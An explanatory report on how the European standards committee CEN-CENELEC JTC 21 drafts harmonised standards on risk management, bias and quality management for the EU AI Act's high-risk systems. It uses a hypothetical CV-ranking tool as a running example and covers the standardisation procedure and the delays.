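# European standards for AI risk management and bias measurement: the work of CEN-CENELEC JTC 21

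## The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and the place of standards

CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is a committee that writes European technical standards for artificial intelligence. Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set it up in June 2021, and much of its work supports the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (the AI Act). The Act states in general terms what the developers of certain AI systems must achieve. The standards, most of which are still drafts, are meant to supply the detail, such as how to run a risk assessment or examine a data set for bias.

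The AI Act grades AI systems by the harm they could do. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels, from nine banned practices, including social scoring, down to the many systems that pose little or no risk. JTC 21's standards for the Act concern high-risk systems, which are just below the bans and must meet the Act's strictest product requirements. Those requirements start to apply in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026).

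### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for.

Under the product route, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the EU laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require an outside body to check the product before sale. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists toys, radio equipment and medical devices as examples of products covered by Annex I.

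The EU narrowed this route in July 2026 with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the amended Act, AI that only assists users or makes a product run more efficiently does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The EU removed machinery from the Act's direct scope at the same time, as Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. The Commission must instead write the Act's requirements into the Machinery Regulation, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

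The other route to high-risk status is a list of sensitive uses, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and elections. The employment area includes systems that analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates.

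A developer can claim an exemption from this list if its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The developer must document this assessment before selling the system. But *Article 6*, the European Commission's text of the classification rule, does not allow the exemption for any system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, including how well they are likely to perform at work.

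A hypothetical company sells software that ranks job applicants. An employer uploads a vacancy and a few hundred CVs. The software compares each CV with the vacancy and with records of past hiring, gives every applicant a score and lists them from best match to worst. A recruiter starts reading at the top and can overrule the order.

Recruiters' freedom to override the ranking does not take the software out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, describes a nearly identical tool and classes it as high-risk because the ranking remains "a primary input for decision-making" even where recruiters can override it. The Commission's concern is that the tool could rank groups such as women or people with disabilities too low or drop them altogether. Software that only schedules interviews qualifies for the exemption, and a tool that helps applicants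 improve their own CVs is not on the high-risk list at all. These examples come from guidelines that were still a draft in July 2026, when the Commission invited comments on them in *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, so details may change. The ranking company would gain little from a change, because the list explicitly includes its use and scoring applicants is profiling.

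The company is the provider of the system. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name, so the company would still be the provider if it hired a contractor to build the model. The employer that uses the software is the deployer and has a separate, lighter set of duties. The provider also sets the system's intended purpose, which affects the system's classification and most of the provider's duties. It does this partly through advertising, because the legal definition of intended purpose covers sales materials as well as the instructions and technical documentation.

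### What the provider must do

Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for high-risk systems, and Article 17 sets one for their providers. In brief, providers must do the following.

- Article 9, risk management: run a continuing process, over the system's whole life, to find, evaluate and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
- Article 10, data: train, validate and test the system on suitable data, and examine that data for bias.
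- Article 11, technical documentation: write a file that demonstrates compliance before the system goes on sale, and keep it up to date.
- Article 12, record-keeping: build the system so that it logs events automatically.
- Article 13, transparency: give deployers instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and known risks.
- Article 14, human oversight: design the system so that people can monitor it, disregard its output and stop it.
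- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: reach an appropriate level of all three and hold it.
- Article 17, quality management: keep written policies and procedures for all of this, with named responsibilities.

Articles 9 and 10 of the AI Act contain quite a lot about process, but no numerical thresholds or method for setting them. Article 9 gives an order of preference for dealing with a risk: design it out as far as technically feasible, then control what remains, then inform and train the deployer. Article 10 lists eight headings for data practices, including the origin of the data and gaps in it.

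The European Commission's official text of *Article 9* requires the provider's measures to bring residual risk, the risk that remains after control measures, to a level "judged to be acceptable". The Act defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe, so the engineer first needs a scale of severity. She must decide, for example, how bad it is for a well-qualified applicant to come 80th instead of fifth, and whether it is worse if the same person comes 80th at every employer that bought the software. Then she needs a limit. If tests show that the software badly misplaces one qualified applicant in fifty, she can't tell from Article 9 whether the company may sell it. Article 9 doesn't specify who judges the risk either; in practice the company judges first and a public authority may disagree later. The overall residual risk must be acceptable too, so she needs some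 way of adding the risk of discrimination to quite different risks, such as a leak of applicants' data.

The same article requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so the company can't run the test first and then choose a pass mark that its software clears. But it still picks both the metric and the pass mark.

The European Commission's *Article 10* leaves a similar gap. It requires data sets to be "sufficiently representative" in view of the system's purpose, but does not specify whom they must represent. For a hiring system, this could be the people who usually apply for the jobs, the people who could do them, or the country's working population. If 3% of the CVs in the training data come from people over 55, that may match one software firm's past applicants but fall far short for a hospital. The article does require the provider to take account of the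 place and setting of use, so CVs from Germany alone will probably not be enough for a product sold in Portugal, but it sets no minimum sample for any group. The aai-institute's *Data Governance*, a guide for engineers, also criticises the article for listing practices that are supposed to make up data governance without fully defining the term.

### Essential requirements and voluntary standards

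EU lawmakers deliberately write product law this way. Until the mid-1980s they tried to put technical specifications into law, product by product. Governments had to agree on every detail, and by the time they did, the technology had often moved on. In 1985 lawmakers adopted what they called the New Approach. Under it, legislation contains only "essential requirements" and leaves the technical detail to European standards, as the European Commission recounted in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. An essential requirement is a result that the product must achieve, and engineers decide how to achieve it.

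The EU renewed the model in 2008, mostly to improve enforcement and consistency, and now calls it the New Legislative Framework. Regulation 765/2008 set rules for accreditation, the official confirmation that a testing or certification body is competent, and a companion decision supplied definitions and procedures for later product laws to copy. The AI Act is one of those laws. A recital in its preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, ties its high-risk rules to the 2008 regulation, and much of its vocabulary is that of product law. The ranking company "places" its software "on the market", puts it through a conformity assessment (a check, before sale or use, that it meets the requirements) and gives it the CE marking also found on toys and toasters.

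Toy safety shows how EU law and standards divide the work. The law's essential requirement is that toys for children under three, and any parts that come off them, be too large to swallow or inhale, which is about as general as the AI Act's "judged to be acceptable". The European standard EN 71-1 ("EN" marks an adopted standard) gives the detailed test, which uses a small metal cylinder, a little over three centimetres across, with a sloping floor. The tester places the toy or loose part in the cylinder, without squeezing it and in whatever position fits best. If it goes in completely, it is too small. Two laboratories in different countries will nearly always get the same result, and neither has to decide how much choking risk is acceptable, because the people who chose the cylinder's dimensions settled that.

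Such standards are voluntary, and a manufacturer may prove in some other way that its product meets the law. The AI Act keeps this freedom, but Article 17 requires a provider that does not apply the relevant standards in full to write down what it does instead. Most manufacturers follow the standards anyway, because the law then presumes that the product complies, and because working out a defensible alternative costs money. For a small company with one product, the alternative may be mostly theoretical. Although the standards are voluntary, lawmakers gave their late arrival as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties in 2026. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), describes standards as "technical solutions" for providers and attributes part of an unexpectedly heavy compliance burden to their delay.

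The EU leaves the writing of standards to three private associations that it recognises. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, covers most products and services; CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization, covers electrical ones; and ETSI covers telecommunications. CEN's members are the national standards bodies, one per country, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. CENELEC's are the corresponding national electrotechnical committees. The national bodies recruit experts from companies, universities and civil society groups, gather comments on drafts in their own countries and publish the finished European standard as a national one, which is why a German buyer sees the toy standard under the name DIN EN 71-1. Experts who want to help write the AI standards also apply through a national body, according to the European Commission's answers to common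 questions about AI standards.

### Fundamental rights in a product law

The AI Act uses the New Legislative Framework to protect fundamental rights, which the framework was not designed to do. Product laws under the framework mostly protect health and safety. Some cover other matters, but usually ones that engineers can measure, such as whether a radio interferes with other equipment. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to identify and reduce risks to the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, which include privacy and freedom from discrimination, as well as risks to health and safety.

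For the ranking company, the addition is nearly all that matters, because a ranked list does not physically injure anyone. The Commission argues that recruitment belongs on the high-risk list because such systems can repeat old patterns of discrimination.

Standards committees have long experience with physical harm. Accident records show how often a type of machine injures people, doctors can grade the injuries, and victims know they were hurt. A job applicant whom hiring software ranked 80th usually knows only that no one called. The European Commission says the AI Act is needed partly because it is often impossible to find out why a system produced a given result, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was treated unfairly in a hiring decision. The Act's definition of risk requires both the frequency and the severity of harm, but the frequency of unfair treatment is difficult to estimate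 and there is no agreed scale for its severity.

Choosing the width of the toy cylinder was a value judgement of a sort, since a wider one would keep more toys off the market and perhaps save a few more children. Few people minded leaving that choice to a technical committee, but parliaments and courts normally decide questions about rights. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission called standardisation a "private, independently operating activity, market driven and consensus-based". The Commission checks that a standard matches the law but does not draft the technical content. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, whose complaint prompted the inquiry, objected that the public cannot see whom the drafters work for, although their rules will affect fundamental rights.

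Some articles of the Act are harder to write standards for than others. Checking whether the ranking software logs each list it produces is nearly as easy as measuring a toy, and a standard can specify the log's contents without raising contentious questions about rights. A standard can also specify how to count the women and men among the top ten applicants. It is much harder for a standard to set how large a difference between them the company may leave in place, because under EU discrimination law the answer can depend on what caused the difference and whether the employer has a good reason for it.

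## How a harmonised standard is requested, drafted, voted on and cited

Regulation 1025/2012 (European Union, 2012) sets the rules for harmonised standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. CEN and CENELEC draft and vote on their standards under their *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026). The Commission then decides whether to give the finished standard legal effect.

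| Step | Who acts | What results |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission, with member states' approval | Standardisation request |
| Acceptance | CEN and CENELEC | Acceptance or refusal |
| Drafting | Technical committee (for AI, JTC 21) | Working draft |
| Assessment | Commission | Comments on the draft, later a verdict on the final text |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies | Votes and comments on the prEN |
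| Handling of comments | Technical committee | Revised draft |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Approved or rejected text |
| Ratification | CEN and CENELEC | EN |
| National adoption | Each national standards body | National standard, such as a DIN EN |
| Citation | Commission | Reference in the Official Journal |

Suppose JTC 21 is writing a standard on bias, and an expert proposes a clause requiring providers of hiring software to compare the share of female applicants who reach the top ten with the share of male applicants who do. A company that sells ranking software would want to know whether it will ever be able to rely on that clause.

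### The request

The Commission first drafts a standardisation request and consults stakeholders on it. It then revises the text, which member states must approve before it becomes a formal mandate, according to *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade board, Kommerskollegium. The Commission must also consult interest groups that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental causes and workers, and that receive EU funding for their standards work. The resulting decision sets out what the standards must cover and when they are due.

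CEN and CENELEC have a month to answer the request. They are private bodies and may refuse, in which case the Commission would have to fill the gap another way, such as by writing common specifications itself. Accepting the request does not guarantee that they will deliver the standards, as the AI standards have shown.

The Commission made its first AI request, C(2023)3215, also known as M/593, in May 2023. Lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, so the drafters started work from a bill that kept changing. The request covered standards on ten subjects, shown here with the corresponding articles of the final Act: risk management (Article 9), the governance and quality of data sets (Article 10), logging (Article 12), transparency (Article 13), human oversight (Article 14), accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (all Article 15), quality management (Article 17) and conformity assessment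 (Article 43). The item on data sets explicitly included procedures for detecting and dealing with bias, so the top-ten clause is within its scope.

In 2025 the Commission replaced this request with C(2025)3871, or M/613, which refers to the Act as adopted and deals specifically with high-risk systems. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that the new request covers "Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43", but this list is probably imprecise. It omits Article 9, on risk management, although the Commission named the risk management standard in the same reply as one of the main standards covering the request. It also includes Article 11, on technical documentation, which was not one of the ten subjects in 2023.

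The request also requires CEN and CENELEC to report to the Commission every six months. Each report must describe what they have done to get small companies and civil society groups properly represented. The Commission gives the standards bodies little other instruction on how to run their committees.

### Drafting and the Commission's checklist

Once CEN and CENELEC have accepted the request, the technical committee opens a work item and assigns it to a working group of experts. The group writes by consensus, which in standards work means that nobody keeps up a serious objection, even if some members disagree. Drafts often stall at this stage. If half the group thinks a top-ten count is crude and the other half thinks any alternative is too complicated for small companies, the clause can stay under discussion for months without anyone voting it down.

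Commission officials attend the meetings as observers. When the Commission replied to the Ombudsman, seven had registered with JTC 21, five of them from the unit that oversees the AI Act's implementation. They explain what the law requires and point out problems, but they do not vote or draft. The Commission presents this as a way to find problems before a standard is finished. It used to rely on outside consultants to assess standards, and it admits that flaws commonly surfaced under that system only when the standards bodies offered a finished text for citation.

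In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards at once. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, with the way the standards fitted together, and with their structure and scope. They used a checklist that the Commission and CEN-CENELEC had agreed for the outside consultants, and the Commission intends to base its final assessment on the same list. The criteria it described to the Ombudsman come to this:

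- The standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Its tests must be reproducible and appropriate.
- The tests must show in an objectively verifiable way whether a system meets the legal requirements.
- Its requirements must concern the design and properties of the product. They must not concern the company or its competence and resources.
- It must be coherent with EU law, without interpreting the law or repeating it unsuitably.

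The cylinder test for toys meets all of these easily, whoever runs the factory.

The top-ten clause does fairly well on the first criterion. A clause that told providers to "use an appropriate fairness metric" would fail it, because a company could try six metrics and report the one on which its software looked best. But the top-ten clause's test is not yet reproducible. Two laboratories with the same software will get different shares if they use different CVs, so the standard has to supply the CVs or specify exactly how to assemble them. It also has to specify how to run the test when a vacancy attracts only eight applicants.

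The criterion about products and companies fits the AI Act poorly. It would exclude a clause requiring the provider to employ a specialist in discrimination, and that exclusion seems reasonable in a product standard. But Article 17 covers the provider's own procedures, and Article 9 covers a process that the provider keeps running for years. A standard for either article that described only the properties of the software would omit most of what the law requires. The Commission will presumably have to apply the criterion loosely to these two standards, and it did not tell the Ombudsman how it would do so.

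The ban on interpreting the law is also hard to reconcile with the ban on arbitrary choices. If the experts add a limit, so that software fails when the two shares differ by more than ten percentage points, the provider has no discretion and anyone can check the result. But setting that limit comes close to interpreting how much unequal treatment EU law permits. If the experts leave the number out, each provider sets its own. Some wording might comply with both bans, for instance by fixing the measurement and how a provider must justify its limit, but it would still leave the provider some choice.

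An existing international standard can't always take the place of a new European one. The European Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, as a possible basis for Article 17, but rejected it because of "foundational differences" between the two texts' concepts of risk and the purposes of their management systems.

### Enquiry, comments and formal vote

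When the committee is satisfied with its draft, CEN and CENELEC issue it as a prEN and open the public enquiry, which normally lasts about three months. Anyone with an interest can comment through the national standards bodies. A Danish trade union, for example, would write to the Danish body, which decides what to send on. Each national body also votes on the draft.

The committee then has to address each comment. Spain's standards body might point out that a top-ten count is not very informative for a vacancy with 2,000 applicants, and propose the top 5% instead. The working group can accept this, reject it or find a third wording, and it records its decision. A contentious draft can attract hundreds of comments or more, which take a long time to work through. The committee may have to repeat the enquiry if the vote fails or if the changes make the text practically new.

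In the formal vote, the national bodies accept or reject the final text as it stands. Approval requires more than a simple majority, and larger countries' votes count for more. Separate approval criteria apply to anything the Commission has requested. CEN's *Voting policy* explains that clause 6.2 of the internal regulations covers ordinary standards, while clause 6.4 covers requested ones, including the earlier decisions to accept a request and to open the work items it needs.

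The separate rules stem from a 2022 amendment to Regulation 1025/2012, which reserves decisions on requested standards for the national standards bodies of EU and other European Economic Area countries. According to a European Parliament summary, the purpose is to bring the whole internal decision-making process into line with what the EU institutions expect of an officially recognised standards organisation.

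In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that the most delayed AI drafts could skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive.

Ratification, which is a formality, then turns the approved text into an EN. All national bodies, including those that voted against the text, must adopt it as a national standard, usually within six months, and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. The ranking company can now buy the standard from its national body and apply the top-ten clause (or the top 5% clause), but it gets no legal benefit from doing so yet.

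### Annex ZA and citation

The legal benefit depends partly on Annex ZA, a table at the back of the standard. It lists the legal requirements that the standard is meant to cover and the clauses that cover each one. For example, a row in the bias standard might pair the Article 10 duty to examine data for possible biases with clauses 6 and 7.

The table matters because a standard seldom covers a whole article. Article 10 also requires data sets to be sufficiently representative. If no row in Annex ZA mentions that requirement, the company can follow every clause of the standard and still have to show by other means that its CVs are sufficiently representative. A standard may also contain useful advice that corresponds to no legal requirement, and following that advice gives no presumption of conformity.

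Annex ZA has no legal effect until the Commission cites the standard. CEN and CENELEC submit the finished text to the Commission, which checks it against the Act and the request. For most products the Commission can still call on outside consultants, but for AI it has chosen to use its own staff, with support from its Joint Research Centre. If the standard passes, the Commission adopts a decision and publishes the reference in the Official Journal. Such references used to appear in the C series, among notices and announcements, but now appear in the L series, with legislation.

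The Commission can also decline to cite a standard, which leaves providers who prepared for it with only a voluntary document. CEN and CENELEC cannot overrule that decision. The Commission cannot rewrite a clause it dislikes, so in practice either the text goes back to the committee or the Commission reconsiders common specifications. When the Commission replied to the Ombudsman, it had not cited any standard for the AI Act.

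### Objections after citation

A cited standard can still lose its status. Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object if it believes the standard does not fully meet the requirements it is supposed to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep the reference, keep it with a restriction or withdraw it, and publishes the decision on its website.

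Suppose France finds that software that passes the top 5% test still ranks applicants over 55 at the bottom, because the clause covers only sex. France could object that the standard does not meet the requirements of Article 10. The Commission might keep the citation but exclude the clause from the presumption of conformity, or state that the standard covers only bias between women and men.

The Ombudsman asked the Commission whether the standards' impact on fundamental rights was a reason to disclose who sits on JTC 21 and what it is working on. The Commission replied by pointing to formal objections, among other checks. The objection procedure is a real but narrow safeguard. A rejected applicant, an equality body or a campaign group cannot use it directly and would have to persuade a government or Parliament to object for them. The Commission also judges objections to standards that it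 has itself assessed and approved.

### The proposal to replace the Regulation

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012, mainly because it considers the current system slow. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), developing a standard takes six years on average, and the Commission estimates that its measures would cut this to four. At the current average, a standard requested in May 2023 would be ready in mid-2029, well after the AI Act's high-risk duties start to apply. Four years would bring that forward to 2027, a few months before the first of those duties apply.

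Some of the saving is meant to come from clearer deadlines for the standards the Commission requests. The AI requests had deadlines too, so deadlines alone are unlikely to achieve much. More may depend on what happens when a committee misses one. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) describes the proposal's common specifications as a back-up for when full standards are not ready, and the Commission calls them a targeted fallback.

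The proposal would also let companies use interim documents to support conformity while the full standard is in preparation. Davide Galli, the president of SMEunited, which represents small businesses, welcomed this in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), arguing that small firms might benefit from the presumption of conformity sooner if the Commission could cite technical specifications. A technical specification is a lighter document than an EN, and CEN can adopt one without a public enquiry. Skipping the enquiry to save time may be worthwhile for battery connectors, but for a measure of discrimination it would remove the only stage at which outsiders can comment on the draft, so much depends on the conditions lawmakers attach.

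A third change would let the Commission ask standards developers other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI to contribute technical work where a need is urgent or highly specialised, and make more use of outside technical specifications under set conditions. Writing for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* and argued that the present system has adapted poorly to software. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, a Greek organisation for open technologies, made a more specific case for it in *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), arguing that many of the most important standards in computing already come from bodies that the EU does not officially recognise.

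Manufacturers are less keen. Before the proposal came out, Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, argued that the number of recognised organisations should stay the same. SMEunited, Small Business Standards (SBS) and the European Builders Confederation worry about fragmentation if the Commission uses newly recognised organisations, or common specifications, other than as a last resort. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, which supports the rest of the proposal, shares their concern about common specifications. It adds that the Commission has proposed a different procedure for them in another legislative package, so companies could face two sets of rules for the same instrument.

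The proposal would require the standards organisations to publish a list of all the stakeholders who take part in developing each standard, according to ΕΕΛΛΑΚ. This would partly meet the request Corporate Europe Observatory made in its complaint about the AI standards. The proposal would also strengthen the duty to involve small companies, civil society, academia and public authorities, and would create repositories where anyone could read standards developed under EU law free of charge. Standards bodies earn money by selling standards, so the lost income would have to be replaced. The three small-business groups accept free access but do not want it paid for out of the funding that sends their experts to committee meetings. They also object that the proposal seems to confine their role to standards that support EU legislation, when most of the standards their members use have other purposes.

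CEN and CENELEC's *European Product Act*, which sets out what the two bodies wanted before the Commission published its text, asked for harmonised standards to remain the preferred tool and for "stable, transparent procedures" for citation. The second request has support elsewhere in industry. DIGITALEUROPE's *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025), a paper from the digital industry's trade association, argued that the main problems, including delays in citation, lay in how the EU had come to apply the 2012 Regulation. If that is right, a new law will help only as far as it speeds up the Commission's part of the process. CEN and CENELEC have meanwhile started to change their own part by approving a new kind of document, the European Agile Specification, which is supposed to reach the market faster than an ordinary standard.

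Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal, and both can amend it. National governments are at an early stage. Sweden's consultation opened on 6 November with Regeringskansliet's *Remiss av Förslag till Europaparlamentets och rådets förordning om europeisk standardisering* (2026). The *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which SBS published with the other two small-business groups on 3 December, calls for stronger representation of small companies. Until a new regulation takes effect, JTC 21 has to work on the AI standards under the old one.

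## The joint committee, its programme of standards and the delay

CEN and CENELEC had until April 2025 to deliver the standards for high-risk AI systems. By late October 2026 JTC 21 had finished one of them, on quality management. EU lawmakers had postponed the duties for high-risk systems by a year or more, partly because the other standards were missing.

### The committee and its working groups

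CEN and CENELEC created JTC 21 on the advice of several planning documents, including a German roadmap for AI standards, according to CEN-CENELEC. The Danish standards body, DS, runs the secretariat. Experts draft the standards in five working groups. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports on the groups' progress. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces the newsletter with a task group of the committee.

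- Working group 1 is a strategic advisory group. It is writing a guide to how the standards fit together.
- Working group 2, on operational aspects, writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.
- Working group 3, on engineering aspects, writes the standards on data sets and bias. It also works on tests for systems that process language or images.
- Working group 4, on foundational and societal aspects, writes a "trustworthiness framework" that covers logging, transparency and human oversight, among other projects on ethics and the environment.
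- Working group 5 writes the cybersecurity standard.

A fault in a product can concern several of these groups. Suppose the ranking company finds that its software places women lower than equally qualified men. Working group 3's bias standard should help it measure the difference, and working group 2's risk standard should help it decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Working group 4 covers what the software must log and what the company must tell employers. If the groups use a word such as "risk" differently, the company will get inconsistent instructions. According to ETUC's newsletter of December 2025, a task group of the committee expected inconsistencies, gaps and overlaps between the drafts, and planned to look for common terms and trace specific examples from one document to the next.

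The drafts also depend on each other formally. The logging draft, which iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* reproduces in part, incorporates requirements from three other documents: the quality management standard, an international standard on logging and the draft on risk management. It requires the provider to use the hazardous situations it has identified to decide how much its logs must record. If one of those situations could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. For hiring software that could be a long time, since a rejected applicant may only learn of a problem years later, if at all. The method for identifying hazardous situations belongs to the risk management standard, so if the logging standard came out first, a provider could not fully apply it.

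### The standards and their status

The request covers only part of the committee's work. In July 2026 JTC 21 had 18 published standards and 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body. The table lists the main standards JTC 21 is writing for the AI Act and the last reported stage of each. The European Parliament's research note confirms that all of them except EN 18286 were still in development in October 2026.

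| Standard | Subject | Article of the Act | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Adoption in July 2026, citation in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft; went to the Commission for review after December 2025 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Draft; entered public enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | Draft |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | Draft |
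| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft; under revision after a Commission review in late 2025 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Draft; due at the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets | 10 | Draft; due at the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | Draft; enquiry planned for February 2026 |

The division of subjects has also changed. In February 2026 prEN 18229 had two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight, and the other on accuracy and robustness. By July it had three, one each on logging, transparency and human oversight. It no longer covers accuracy and robustness, which Article 15 requires. The Luxembourg data sheet lists no other general standard for them, but it covers only the committee's major projects.

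It does include methods for evaluating particular kinds of system. One of these, ISO/IEC 23282, covers software that processes language. The ranking company would want this standard because its software reads CVs, but a test of how accurately the software extracts "five years of welding experience" from a CV won't show whether the software ranks welders fairly.

### EN 18286, the first finished standard

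Working group 2 unanimously agreed on the draft of EN 18286 on 14 October 2025, but the national standards bodies rejected it in the public enquiry that closed in January 2026. Too few countries voted in favour, and the draft also fell short on the count weighted by population. It received 1,288 comments, more than 20 per page over roughly 55 pages. The group met in London for five days in March to deal with disputed answers to those comments. A formal vote on the revised text closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, a catalogue entry that includes part of the October 2025 draft.

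CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. Companies could follow the final text from then on, but doing so brought no legal advantage until 14 October 2026, when the Commission's Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation five days later. Digital Policy Alert describes the standard as "in force" since 14 October, but it remains voluntary.

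*EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), CEN-CENELEC's announcement of 30 July, says that the standard "changes everything", which is a large claim for a document that mainly serves one article. The October 2025 draft treats quality as meeting every duty that the Act places on providers. Its clauses cover how a company organises itself to do so, including who is responsible for what, how staff check a design, how the company controls its suppliers and how it handles changes, complaints and serious incidents after sale. An annex describes how to consult people about effects on their fundamental rights. The ranking company might use it to plan interviews with trade unions and disability groups.

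A company could do all this well and still sell a poor product. EN 18286 can require the ranking company to have a procedure for validating its software, with a named person in charge, but the choice of bias measure and its limit are left to other standards. An annex to the draft explains how it works with those standards, nearly all of which are still unfinished.

The legal value of the citation for Article 17 is also unclear. In the preamble to its 2025 standardisation request, the European Commission described the presumption of conformity as covering the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which do not include Article 17. The Commission presumably still expects the citation to help providers, since it would otherwise have had little reason to make it, but a cautious provider would keep its own evidence of compliance with Article 17.

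### International standards and the case of ISO/IEC 42001

JTC 21 can use international standards instead of writing everything itself. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, which had published 44 standards by July 2026. Agreements between the European and international organisations allow a European standard to refer to an international one or adopt it whole. The European Commission prefers this where the international text fits the AI Act.

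ISO/IEC 24970 describes common logging functions and a way to structure the information they record. SC 42 led the work and JTC 21 followed in parallel, with a European enquiry that ran until 10 February 2026. JTC 21 expects the standard to support Article 12 of the AI Act at least in part, if the Commission's assessment is positive. JTC 21's own logging draft adds the purposes for which the Act requires logs, such as identifying situations in which the system may present a risk and helping the deployer monitor the system.

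The Commission rejected the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management because the standard's purpose and concept of risk differ from the Act's. Many companies would have liked to rely on it, since it came out in 2023 and certification bodies already audit against it.

ISO's management standards define risk broadly, as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad. An organisation looks for whatever might keep its management system from achieving its intended results. The AI Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO concept, the ranking company could list the loss of a big customer as a serious risk, along with a discrimination lawsuit, partly because the lawsuit would threaten the company itself. Under the Act, it has to reduce the risk that the software wrongly ranks qualified applicants lower, even if no applicant sues and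 every customer is satisfied.

ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their AI affects individuals and society, but it largely lets them choose their own objectives. A company sets its own AI policy and builds a management system to carry it out, whereas Article 17 requires a system that ensures compliance with the Act. An auditor could therefore find that the ranking company follows its own policy without establishing that the policy is strict enough to comply with the Act.

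CEN and CENELEC nevertheless put ISO/IEC 42001 to a separate enquiry, from November 2025 to February 2026, with the aim of adopting it as a European standard. They do not intend it to be a harmonised standard for the AI Act, so buyers cannot assume that a standard with "EN" in front of its number gives a presumption of conformity. Companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 need not start again, because the draft of EN 18286 includes a table matching its clauses to those of the international standard and encourages companies to build the new requirements into their existing procedures.

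### Why the standards are late

The first deadline was probably never realistic. CEN and CENELEC had less than two years from the request of May 2023 to write standards on ten subjects, and the final text of the Act appeared only nine months before the deadline. The Commission extended the deadline in its new request of June 2025. The European Parliament's research note gives the new deadline as August 2025, but slides in a Council of the EU document give August 2026. The committee missed both, since EN 18286 was the only requested standard it had finished by August 2026.

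When the Commission reviewed the drafts in February 2025, two months before the first deadline, they were not close to ready. The officials who read all of them criticised the level of technical detail, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Problems with scope can take longer to fix than a vague clause, because the committee may have to move material between documents and reopen agreements that took months to reach. JTC 21 approved new scopes for both parts of the trustworthiness framework that autumn, and in December it was still clarifying which organisations the risk management standard applied to.

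At the Copenhagen plenary in November 2025, the Commission attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. About 200 people from 22 European countries had registered for that meeting, but the committee seems to have had too few people with both the knowledge and the time to write standards. The data set standard had no working draft at that point, and ETUC's December newsletter included a plea for more contributions to it. The Commission funds some of the missing expertise through grants that CEN and CENELEC can use to hire experts, and through StandICT, a programme that has distributed over €7 million to more than 900 European specialists in digital standards generally.

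More experts would not necessarily have sped up every draft. In late 2025, working group 2 had over 400 "reconsideration requests" to deal with on the risk management draft. Experts make these requests when they disagree with the editor's answer to a comment and want the group to review it. In November the group had finished with the definitions and one of the main clauses, and was working through the next. The backlog seems to reflect disagreement more than a lack of people, although a shortage of editors would make the requests slower to settle.

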